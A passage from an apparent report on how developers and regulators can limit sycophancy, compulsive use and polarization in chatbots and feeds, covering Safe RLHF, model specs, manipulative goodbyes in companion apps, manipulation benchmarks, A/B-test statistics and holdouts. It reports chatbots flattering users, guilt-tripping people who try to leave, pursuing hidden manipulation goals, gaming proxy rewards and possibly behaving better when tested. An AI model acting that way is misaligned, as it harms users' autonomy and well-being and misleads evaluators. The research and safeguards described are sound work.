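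A developer could instead ask raters a different question, such as which answer the user would be more grateful for in a month, but raters would then be guessing about a stranger's future. The developer could also subtract a penalty for unjustified agreement from the reward model's score, though a large enough gain in approval can outweigh it, as with a penalty in a feed.

### A separate score for harm

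When a rater has to choose between an appealing answer that does harm and a dull one that doesn't, the developer can't see or adjust how the rater weighs appeal against harm. In Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University, raters say which answer is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. They also mark whether each answer is harmful at all.

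The first set of judgements trains a reward model. The second trains a cost model, which gives harmful answers a score above zero and safe ones a score below it. The chatbot's training then has a cap:

maximise average reward, with average cost at most 0

The software adjusts the penalty weight, λ, to meet the cap, as it can in a feed.

Dai and colleagues were concerned with harms such as violence and abuse, but a developer could train a cost model on unjustified agreement. Suppose a user asks whether to send a furious message to their sister, and the two models score three possible replies as follows. (The scores are invented.)

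| Reply | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Says she deserves it and urges the user to send it | 3 | 2 |
| Sympathises and suggests waiting until morning | 2 | −1 |
| Refuses to discuss it | −1 | −2 |

A chatbot that always gave the first reply would exceed the cap. If it gave the first reply a third of the time and the second otherwise, the safe replies would offset the harmful ones, bringing its average cost to zero. Its average reward would be 2.33, compared with 2 for always giving the second. The chatbot could also give the harmful replies only to users who welcome them, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. A cap on every reply would prevent this, but each mistake by the cost model would then block a good answer or let a bad one through.

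Scoring single replies also misses users' reliance on the chatbot. To limit reliance, a developer would need raters to judge weeks of transcripts, which takes far longer and raises privacy problems.

Later methods reduced the computing this kind of training requires. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), also from 2023, uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely. MODPO, a version that handles several goals at once, has since been tested on political slant.

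### More engaging news without more slant

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, asked whether a language model could make news articles more engaging without making them more partisan. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 13,508 *New York Times* articles, published between January 2019 and May 2021, for engagement and political polarization. People rated about 1,000 of the articles as a check.

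The more engaging articles tended to be more polarizing, even after the researchers controlled for topic. When they asked GPT-4o-mini only to make articles more engaging, the rewritten versions were also more polarizing on average, and the articles that gained most in engagement gained most in polarization. Asking for less engaging versions had the opposite effect.

The researchers then trained an open model, Llama-3-8B, to rewrite articles by showing it pairs of originals and livelier versions. Next they trained a reward model on comparisons that captured how much slant the newspaper would want. Finally, they trained the writing model on which versions were more engaging, using the reward model's slant score as an adjustment.

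The adjustment amounts to a weighted sum. For two versions of an article, A and B, fully successful training changes the model's odds of writing A instead of B by this amount:

change in log-odds = (w × A's lead in engagement + (1 − w) × A's lead in slant score) / β

Here w is the weight on engagement, 1 − w is the weight on the slant score, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose β is 1, and A leads by 2 on engagement but trails by 3 on the slant score because it is more inflammatory. If w is 0.8, the sum is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and training multiplies the odds of writing A by about 2.7. If w is 0.5, the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the odds fall by about 40%.

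For comparison, the team trained another model on engagement alone. Both models rewrote the 10% of articles that the researchers had set aside, and Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 3 and human raters judged the results. The model trained only on engagement made the articles more engaging and more polarizing. The one trained on both goals also made them more engaging, but did not significantly increase polarization.

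It did so mainly by changing features that affect slant much more than engagement, such as provocative language and a lack of balance. Designers can therefore remove some of the division from engaging text without losing much engagement, but not all of it. When the researchers put more weight on reducing slant, the articles became less polarizing but also less engaging.

The method penalises slant but does not cap it, so a publisher has to try several penalty weights and measure the results. It also holds slant near the level of the original articles, which would let an extreme outlet remain extreme. Raters judged how engaging the articles were, but nobody tested whether readers clicked on them more or came away more hostile. Because the method was applied to single articles, its success is little evidence that it would work in conversations that go on for months.

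### What developers put in writing

Developers also write down how they want a chatbot to behave and train it accordingly. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against written principles, and its ratings replace some of those from humans.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company intends for its chatbot Claude, rules out sycophancy and fostering excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude does them no harm, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while encouraging them to find other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to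 return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

This comes close to a ban on encouraging compulsive use, but it requires the chatbot to work out what a particular user would endorse. Anthropic generally prefers training judgement to setting fixed rules. It worries that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach the model to protect itself at the user's expense. The company accepts that clear rules make violations easier to identify. Without such a rule, an outsider counting cases of "excessive" reliance would first have to decide what is excessive.

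OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revised version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that equally faults models that optimise for immediate approval and models that privately decide what a person "really" wants. For example, a chatbot may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

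Some of the Spec's examples are specific enough to test. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, ChatGPT must not push a paid plan on a free user who is short of money and needs only coding tips and help with emails. In another example, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later request a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they confirm. thezvi would let people set stricter limits on themselves, and a limit that can be lifted with one confirmation may do little for somebody with a compulsion.

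The Spec also addresses division. A user who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court ruling. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it expects them to enjoy hearing it.

A written rule has no effect unless training makes the model follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new version of the Spec either and is exploring training methods to close the gap.

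OpenAI has made progress since GPT-4o. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company began to treat emotional reliance as a safety risk in October 2025. OpenAI defined this as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, and trained ChatGPT to respond by encouraging contact with other people. This training and other changes for sensitive mental health conversations cut undesired replies by 65% to 80%. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that GPT-5 was less than a third as sycophantic as its predecessor, and that the research lab Transluce found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence.

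Developers can therefore train much of this behaviour out of a model. But each new model differed from the last in many ways, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the written rules, the choice of data or the rewards.

### Do return visits bring engagement back?

Rules for the model don't determine how a company chooses between versions of it. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. It said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. However, it also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The company considered its goals aligned with users' goals because people who benefit are more likely to keep paying for a subscription.

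OpenAI had set aside two measures of engagement and kept a third, return visits. Rewarding return visits gives a company less reason to drag conversations out than rewarding minutes does, because a quick answer that satisfies someone counts towards the return rate as much as a two-hour chat. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues also supports OpenAI's choice. In that model, impulse can prolong a session but the user's reflective side decides whether to start one, so a return is better evidence of benefit than a long stay.

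That reasoning fails if people also open the app on impulse. A person may come back every day because they reach for a chatbot whenever they feel anxious. Flattery can also bring people back, as the sycophancy experiments and the GPT-4o episode suggest.

Suppose two versions of a chatbot each have 1,000 users (the figures are invented). The next day, 500 of version A's users return, 450 because it helped them with a task and 50 for reassurance they would rather not need. For version B, 520 return, 430 because it helped them with a task and 90 for reassurance. B has the higher return rate, although A is more useful.

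A company can track a metric without maximising it, unless it uses the metric to decide what to launch. According to the New York Times, return rates were already ChatGPT's main measures of success before the August statement, and two months after the statement OpenAI set a target for daily users. The excluded objective had therefore partly returned in launch decisions.

A company could keep the return rate as its measure and add a guardrail. It might ask a sample of returning users whether their last visit had helped and whether they were using the chatbot more than they wanted to, then reject any version that raised the return rate but worsened those answers. A different test, from OpenAI, is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That expresses an aim, but a company couldn't use it to choose between two versions whose return rates differ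 by 2%.

### Breaks and goodbyes

Some limits need no change to the model. With its August statement, OpenAI introduced a pop-up message to ask users in long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. Some laws now require this feature. The message gives users a chance to reflect on whether to continue. Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither explicitly offers to end the session.

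OpenAI also promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. If it judged those adjustments by how often users return, it would most likely keep the reminders that people ignore. Anderson and colleagues doubt that product features are enough on their own, because a model trained for short-term approval will continue to counteract them.

A stronger rule is possible when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to a goodbye. They first found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two more recent collections. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed half among the most engaged users.

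The researchers then tested six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. The apps responded with emotional manipulation to 37% of 1,200 farewells. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving ("You're leaving already?"). Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie, or described physically holding the user back. Only the apps' half of each conversation was real, although the researchers call these real farewells. The chats were also short, so they don't show how an app treats someone who has used it for a year.

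De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, a figure that is large partly because people normally do little after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger at the attempt to hold them, not enjoyment.

The same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, criticise it to others and consider the company legally liable. This backlash was worst for needy or coercive language. But in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that hints about missing out prolonged conversations more than guilt or coercion did. Commercial pressure could therefore lead companies to remove the needy and coercive messages but keep the more effective hints.

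A developer can ban a chatbot from pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye. Because the user has just said they want to leave, nobody has to estimate their well-being or weigh harm against engagement. The rule could let the chatbot say goodbye back but forbid it to plead, hint at a secret or raise a new subject. Software can check the reply before the user sees it and substitute a plain goodbye if it breaks the rule, and the user would lose almost nothing. The rule needs an exception for anyone who might be saying goodbye because they intend to harm themselves.

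The ban would still cover only a minority of conversations, since most people in the three collections left without saying goodbye. An app could also use a tactic to keep the user a few messages earlier, before they thought of leaving. Training that rewards longer conversations would tend to produce such workarounds, so the ban works best if the developer also stops rewarding length.

### Training for well-being

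A developer could try to give a chatbot a goal other than pleasing people, instead of forbidding bad ways to please them. Anderson and colleagues want every chatbot provider to offer at least one widely available mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. They would keep the ordinary mode for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge an answer at once. The new mode would be for relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, where the answer people welcome is often not the useful one.

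Users would opt in and choose a role for the chatbot. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. Providers would have to disclose what each role optimises for. Anderson and colleagues combine this new objective with guardrails that would set explicit bounds on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouraging a user to escalate a conflict.

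The main difficulty is that well-being is slow and difficult to observe. Suppose a company has a million conversations of 40 replies each. If users put a heart on one reply in a thousand, as they did with Meta's assistant, the company gets 40,000 hearts almost immediately, each attached to a particular reply. If 1% of the conversations come from people who have agreed to a follow-up, and a fifth of them answer a month later, the company gets 2,000 answers, none of which shows which of the 40 replies helped. By then, users may also have changed jobs or made up with their partners for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

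Engineers call the task of working out which earlier action deserves the credit for a later result the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, at rising cost:

| Signal | What it judges | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in each reply | Whether the reply invites the user to see another's perspective, or supports them without endorsing their view | Someone must show that these behaviours lead to better outcomes |
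| Predicted outcome | How a conversation seems likely to turn out, judged from the part so far | The predictor needs real outcomes to learn from |
| Comparison of whole conversations | Which of two conversations left the user with less regret or more clarity | People must report back over time |

One recommended way to reward the predicted outcome is potential-based shaping. After each reply, the chatbot receives a bonus equal to the change in the prediction. If the prediction goes from 0.4 to 0.5, then to 0.45, then to 0.7, the bonuses are 0.1, −0.05 and 0.25. They add up to 0.3, the last prediction minus the first. A chatbot therefore can't collect extra reward by repeatedly upsetting and comforting the user, because the losses cancel the gains. The bonuses give quick feedback without changing which behaviour is best overall, but they only help a system reach a goal that someone has already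 defined.

Anderson and colleagues would collect only a little follow-up survey data, from people who agree to it, and use it for evaluation before any training. Critics may object that such surveys are noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects. They reject the charge of paternalism because users choose the mode and can leave it, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

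The people who most enjoy a chatbot's flattery may be the least likely to switch on a mode that challenges them. The proposal is also untested, as no one has trained a chatbot this way and compared its users with others over several months.

A well-being score would itself be a proxy that an optimiser could exploit. Anderson and colleagues suggest lower regret as one sign of success, but flattery left people in the sycophancy experiments more convinced that they had been right. Someone who still feels that way a month after a quarrel may report no regret, and training would then reward the flattery. To guard against this, a developer would need to measure some outcomes that don't depend on how users judge themselves, such as whether they and the other person are speaking again.

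## How can a designer tell whether the limit holds?

A limit on outrage, division or compulsive use can stop working unnoticed, because ranking and training favour whatever raises engagement, including anything the limit fails to catch. Designers can guard against this by checking in a fixed order. They state exactly what they claim, test the metric, test the product before launch, run a live experiment and keep monitoring afterwards. They also decide, before any results arrive, what would make the company withdraw the new version.

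### A claim that could turn out false

Nobody can test the claim "our app does not encourage unhealthy use", because no particular result would contradict it. A testable version for a companion app might be: "After eight weeks, the share of adult users who say they often use the app more than they want to will be at most one percentage point higher with the new version than with the current one." This specifies the population, the measure, the period, the comparison and the largest acceptable harm. In an app with two million adult users, one percentage point means 20,000 more people who say they overuse it.

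Designers should record their claim before testing it, because a company that measures enough things will find some that look good by chance. If a change has no effect on ten unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, along with their plan to pool the results of all five rankers. This makes it harder to dismiss the small fall in polarization as a chance result picked from many. Users' experience, which declined slightly, was also a registered outcome, so the team could not leave it out unnoticed.

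### Testing the metric

A useful metric gets worse when the harm gets worse. Designers can test a metric by building a deliberately bad version of the product, such as an AI companion that pleads with people to stay, and trying it on informed volunteers. If the metric hardly changes, a good score for the real product is weak evidence that the limit holds.

Counting complaints might well mislead a designer. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people a manipulative and a neutral chatbot reply in each of 11 situations. Participants readily noticed false claims of authority, sexualised role-play and intrusions on privacy. They often missed flattery and politeness used to steer them, or took these for normal chatbot behaviour. Some recognised a manipulative reply but preferred it because it was comforting or entertaining. The study was small and used prepared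 examples, but it suggests that complaints could fall because manipulation has become subtler.

The metric also has to work on the posts users see, which can differ greatly from a random sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate posts are outrage bait, and a filter removes 90 of them and nothing else. Only 10 of the remaining 910 posts, or about 1%, are outrage bait. But if those ten are the most engaging posts left, a ranker that sorts by engagement will put them first, and someone who reads only ten posts will see only outrage bait.

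If outrage attracts engagement, outrage bait that a filter misses has an advantage over calmer posts, and creators can copy the wording that gets through. Similarly, if developers train a chatbot to score well on a flattery detector, training will reward any flattery the detector misses.

Designers should take their test sample from the top of real feeds, after filtering, and have people label it. If the labellers check 300 randomly chosen posts and find no outrage bait, the designers can be 95% confident that it makes up less than 1% of the posts there. A second detector can check larger samples, but it should play no part in ranking or training. It should also be trained on different data from the first, or it may make the same mistakes.

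### Testing a chatbot before launch

Before launching a new ranker, a company can run it on recorded requests and label the posts that would have reached the top. To test a chatbot, designers have to talk to it, or have software do so, and judge its replies.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to bring out six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. Each model answered each prompt once, and three of the 14 also judged all the answers. On average, the judges found the targeted behaviour in 48% of answers. Sycophancy appeared in 13% and "user retention" in 77%, with the latter ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

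The 77% was measured on prompts that invited the behaviour, so it doesn't show how often chatbots try to keep people talking in ordinary conversations. The category covers attempts to build a friendship with the user, whether or not anyone stays longer. The models are now old, and Kran and colleagues could not test them with the private instructions that companies add to their products. A test of single replies also can't detect manipulation that develops over a conversation.

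#### Conversations with a hidden goal

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used longer exchanges, putting 13 models through 1,000 conversations each, with four replies per conversation. The tested model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model exploited a weakness. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 kinds of manipulation, such as encouraging dependency and emotional blackmail.

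Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it was about as capable in general. In a further experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, and its dependency score rose by 0.70 and its emotional blackmail score by 0.36. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, those scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. A company could run the same experiment with its own targets, such as more return visits, as the hidden goal.

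The scores are less reliable as absolute measures. The judge's instructions were not to give zeros lightly, and to count even one extra sentence of sympathy if the chatbot had planned it as a tactic. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person scored, the judge's totals correlated only 0.46 with human ratings, so the two shared about a fifth of their variation. Yue and colleagues also report that simulated users resisted less where manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89. But the same judge scored both resistance and manipulation in one reading of each conversation, which could inflate the correlation.

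#### How consistent are the judges?

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for harm. They avoided psychological harms, which include encouraging excessive engagement, in 44.6% of the relevant conversations. Models also encouraged dependence more often with teenagers than with adults, so a test on adults alone would have underestimated the problem.

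These results come from simulated users instructed to push for a failure, and experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they reviewed. In a separate review, most experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases. When the same judge assessed 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of them. With a judge this inconsistent, a company needs many conversations to tell whether one version is slightly better than another.

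A judge may also favour models from its own developer. *CompanionBench* (2026) warns of this, and in DarkBench the Gemini judge was more lenient than the others about Gemini models' bias towards their own brand. Using judges from several developers makes this easier to spot. CompanionBench also found that role-play models were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom for companionship quality. Raters who judged only how warm or absorbing a companion was could miss this.

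#### Simulated users and real ones

Software that plays the user can hold thousands of test conversations without exposing anyone to harm, but it doesn't behave like a real population. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too alike and too positive in their feedback, and they rarely showed realistic frustration. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators also failed to reproduce the variety of real users in coding and writing tasks. Neither study covered companionship, where a lack of variety would matter even more because the people most at risk may be unusual.

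Simulations can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones. But models may suspect that a conversation is a test and behave better than they would with real users, so designers can't assume that a simulation's errors always overstate the manipulation.

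The same study shows why counting manipulative phrases isn't enough for a designer. In experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, one group read information cards and the others talked to Gemini, which argued for a particular policy, investment or food supplement. Some versions of Gemini were told to use tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear, while others were given only the goal. In the policy conversations, the tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with the instructions and 8.8% without, but people's beliefs and choices changed by similar amounts in both groups.

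When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people's views tended to change less, perhaps because it used these appeals more on people who were already resisting. The effects also varied by topic, and people in India responded differently from those in the other two countries. Testing a chatbot's output can reveal attempted manipulation, but a company needs to study real users in each place where it operates to find out how that output affects them.

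### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Companies often report that an A/B test found no significant difference in some harm, which can mean either that the harm didn't increase or that the test was too small to detect an increase.

Suppose a company measures loss of control on a survey scale and will accept a rise of at most 0.05 standard deviations. The table shows two invented tests. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result.

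| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 400 | 40,000 |
| Measured rise in harm | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.04 to 0.24 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Rise of 0.05 or more ruled out? | No | Yes |

The small test found no significant difference, but the harm could be nearly five times the limit. The rise in the large test was significant but almost certainly within the limit. A rule that approves any version with no significant difference would approve the first version and reject the second, and would reward a company for running small tests.

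A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new version is worse by at least a chosen margin, here 0.05. The company may reject that assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin. A small test usually won't meet this condition, which blocks the launch and gives the company a reason to run a bigger test.

#### How many people does it take?

For an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly:

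people per group = 15.7 / (difference in standard deviations)²

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small in a simple comparison takes about 21,500 people per group. By the same formula, ruling out a rise in polarization of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, if the new version actually causes no harm. Halving that margin would require four times as many.

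Surveying people before the experiment as well can reduce these numbers, because subtracting each person's first answer from their later one removes lasting differences between people. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the experiment needs 2 × (1 − r) times as many people. At a correlation of 0.8, the 21,500 falls to about 8,600, and at 0.9 to about 4,300. Below 0.5, subtracting the first answer adds more noise than it removes. Stray and colleagues compared changes since a baseline survey, which helped them detect a tiny effect with 9,386 participants.

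#### A launch rule with several metrics

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the music service Spotify turns many results into one launch decision. It uses four types of metric:

- Success metrics are ones that the change should improve, such as minutes of music played.
- Guardrail metrics, such as minutes of podcasts played, must pass a non-inferiority test.
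- Deterioration metrics, which include all the success and guardrail metrics, raise an alarm if they get significantly worse.
- Quality metrics show whether the experiment itself worked.

The large test in the table would pass the guardrail check but trigger the deterioration alarm. Both checks are useful because small harms can accumulate. If a company launched ten changes that each raised the harm by 0.02, each could pass the non-inferiority test, but together they would raise the harm by 0.2, four times the margin.

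One quality check compares the sizes of the groups. If software assigns users to two versions with equal probability but 50,000 turn up in one group and 48,000 in the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new version may be crashing for some people, or upsetting them so much that they delete the app before it records anything. In either case, a comparison of the remaining users is no longer fair.

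Because a version has to pass every guardrail, adding more doesn't make a harmful version more likely to pass, but it does make the company more likely to reject a harmless one. If each of three unrelated guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless version, the chance that all three pass it is 51%. Raising each guardrail's chance to about 93% keeps the overall chance at 80% or more, but requires about 50% more people in the test.

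### When the average hides the harm

Suppose a new version reduces late-night use by 2 minutes for 95 users and increases it by 30 minutes for the other 5. The average change is:

(95 × −2 + 5 × 30) / 100 = −0.4 minutes

The average and the typical user's experience have both improved, but five people are losing half an hour of sleep. Optimisation can produce this pattern by itself. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated ratings, and it harmed only the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so.

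Designers can look for such cases by comparing each user's late-night use with that user's habits before the test. If it rose by more than 20 minutes for 5% of people on the new version and 1% of those on the current one, the new version probably caused the four-percentage-point difference. Designers can also set separate limits for groups they have reason to worry about, such as teenagers, people who already use the app heavily, and those who say they are lonely. They should choose these groups in advance, because if they search through enough groups, some will look harmed or protected by chance.

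A company should recruit small groups, such as heavy users, separately. If heavy users make up 5% of the population, an ordinary sample must be 20 times larger than a sample of heavy users alone to include the same number of them. The company should also survey people who leave, because if a new version drives away the users it harms, average well-being among those who remain will rise.

### Keeping some users on an older version

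Most A/B tests last days or weeks, which is too short to see many habits form. A holdout keeps a random group of users on an older version for much longer. Moehring and colleagues, a group of experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, propose that platforms start a new holdout each year and run each one for at least 12 months, so that one is always running. The platform would freeze the group's experience at the start, except for changes meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, without raising engagement or revenue.

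Each platform would publish combined results for at least three kinds of measure: how many users are still active after one, six and twelve months; what users say about their experiences; and indicators of harm or benefit, such as well-being and conflict. To detect unwanted use, Moehring and colleagues suggest tracking very long sessions and use at night or during school hours, along with survey answers about sleep, regret and the activities the platform has displaced.

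The holdout should be representative of the platform's users. If yearly changes are typically a few percentage points, it should be large enough to detect a change of about one point. It should also include extra people from higher-risk groups, such as minors and the top 1% or 0.1% of users by engagement. An independent auditor would inspect both versions of the product, because a company could make the new one look good by neglecting the old one. For example, if the company stopped retraining the holdout's models, that group's recommendations would gradually get worse.

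Twitter and Meta have published results from holdouts that ran for years. Twitter withheld personalised feeds from some users, and Meta withheld advertisements from some of its users. A long holdout can show that a change which reduced use in the first month made people more satisfied after a year. It can also show the combined effect of many small changes that each passed their own test.

A designer has to give the survey answers and harm indicators more weight than retention, because compulsive use can raise retention. A holdout also compares the new product only with the old one, so it will show no difference if both harm people equally.

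#### What a holdout can't see

A holdout can also underestimate effects that spread between users. People in the holdout may have friends on the new version who become angrier and send them angrier posts. The holdout is then exposed to some of the same harm, which shrinks the measured difference between the two groups.

Creators' reactions can also make a holdout understate the effect of a new ranking system. Suppose outrage made up 10% of what people saw before the new system launched. Creators notice that it favours outrage and produce more of it. A year later, outrage makes up 18% of the feed for users with the new ranking and 17% for the holdout, who still have the old one, because the old system now has angrier posts to choose from. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of one percentage point, but if nothing else changed, the new system added eight.

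A company could reduce both problems by assigning each town or language community as a whole to one version. Friends would then usually have the same ranking, and local creators would respond to it. But an experiment with 40 towns gives much less precise results than one that assigns two million individuals separately, and some posts would still spread between groups.

Conversations with companion apps are private, so less harm spreads between users. But users build many of the characters on apps such as Character.ai. If an app promotes the characters that get the most messages, creators have a reason to make their characters clingier, and a holdout group that can talk to the same characters will encounter the clingier versions too.

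### Deciding in advance when to roll back

After launch, a company should keep measuring the same harms with the same tools. If it updates the language model that labels outrage, it should run the old and new versions on the same posts for a while, so that it can tell whether a change in measured outrage comes from the model or from the feed.

Checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a company tests its data ten times as they accumulate, each time at the 5% level, and acts on the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Sequential tests keep that chance at 5% by setting a stricter threshold for each check. A company might still accept more false alarms when testing for a serious harm, since withdrawing a harmless update usually does less damage than leaving a harmful one in place.

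The company should write down the exact result that triggers a withdrawal, who orders it and how soon it must happen. Otherwise, people who have worked on a version for months will decide whether a bad result is bad enough to withdraw it. The company also needs to keep the previous version ready to run. Some events, such as a confirmed case in which the chatbot discouraged someone in danger from seeking help, should trigger a withdrawal without any statistics.

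### A specification for a companion app

Designers have to choose which kind of dependence to limit before they write a specification. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined people who had experienced harm in relationships with AI companions. Common signs of emotional overreliance included seeing the chatbot as a genuine companion, telling it private things and depending on it emotionally. Some people might want to do all of these, so the example below limits use that people say they don't want.

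The goodbye test adapts one by De Freitas and colleagues, in which two people checked the replies for manipulation. The adapted test adds longer conversations. The imaginary app is for adults only and has two million users.

| | Compulsive use | Pressure to stay | Anger at other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | People use the app more than they want to | The app pressures people who say goodbye | The app makes people angrier at someone in their lives |
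| Metric | Share who say they "often" used it more than they wanted to in the past week | Share of goodbyes that the app answers with guilt, teasing hints or other pressure | Change in anger, from 0 to 100, during a chat about a conflict |
| Threshold | At most 1 percentage point above the current version, or 3 points among heavy users | Below 1% | At most 1 point above the current version |
| Population | All users, with the heaviest 5% also analysed separately, including people who quit | Scripted users of the most popular characters, in chats of 5 to 200 messages | Users who agree to answer before and after a chat |
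| Test | Eight-week A/B test with 21,600 answers per group, plus 5,000 per group from heavy users, then a 12-month holdout | 1,000 goodbyes before each launch, labelled by two people | Eight-week A/B test with 9,600 users per group |
| Trigger | Withdraw unless the whole 95% interval is below both thresholds, or if a later sequential test against the holdout shows a rise above either | Cancel the launch at the fourth failure | Withdraw unless the whole 95% interval is below the threshold |

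The group sizes are based on the assumptions that 10% of all users and 25% of heavy users currently say they often overuse the app, and that changes in anger have a standard deviation of 20 points. With these group sizes, a harmless version has about a 93% chance of passing each of the three live checks. In the goodbye test, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.9% with three failures in 1,000 and just above 1% with four.

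Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on user growth should have the authority to order a withdrawal. The managers who released OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update were also trying to bring users back more often.

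## What does the law forbid, and how can outsiders check?

Companies don't have to write or follow a specification like this one unless a law or a court requires it. Lawmakers have tried three approaches. China forbids companies to design companion services for certain purposes, such as inducing addiction. Washington State forbids a list of techniques. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. Depending on the approach, an outsider may have to prove what a company intended, what its product does, or what the company failed to examine.

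These laws address compulsive use far more than outrage or division. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lists harm to civic discourse among the risks that platforms must assess, so it could in principle cover a feed that divides people. But the European Commission, which enforces these duties, focused its 2026 cases about feed design on compulsive use and mental health.

### Forbidding a purpose

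China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt. Providers must not design a service to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A separate article of the rules forbids providers to cater excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships.

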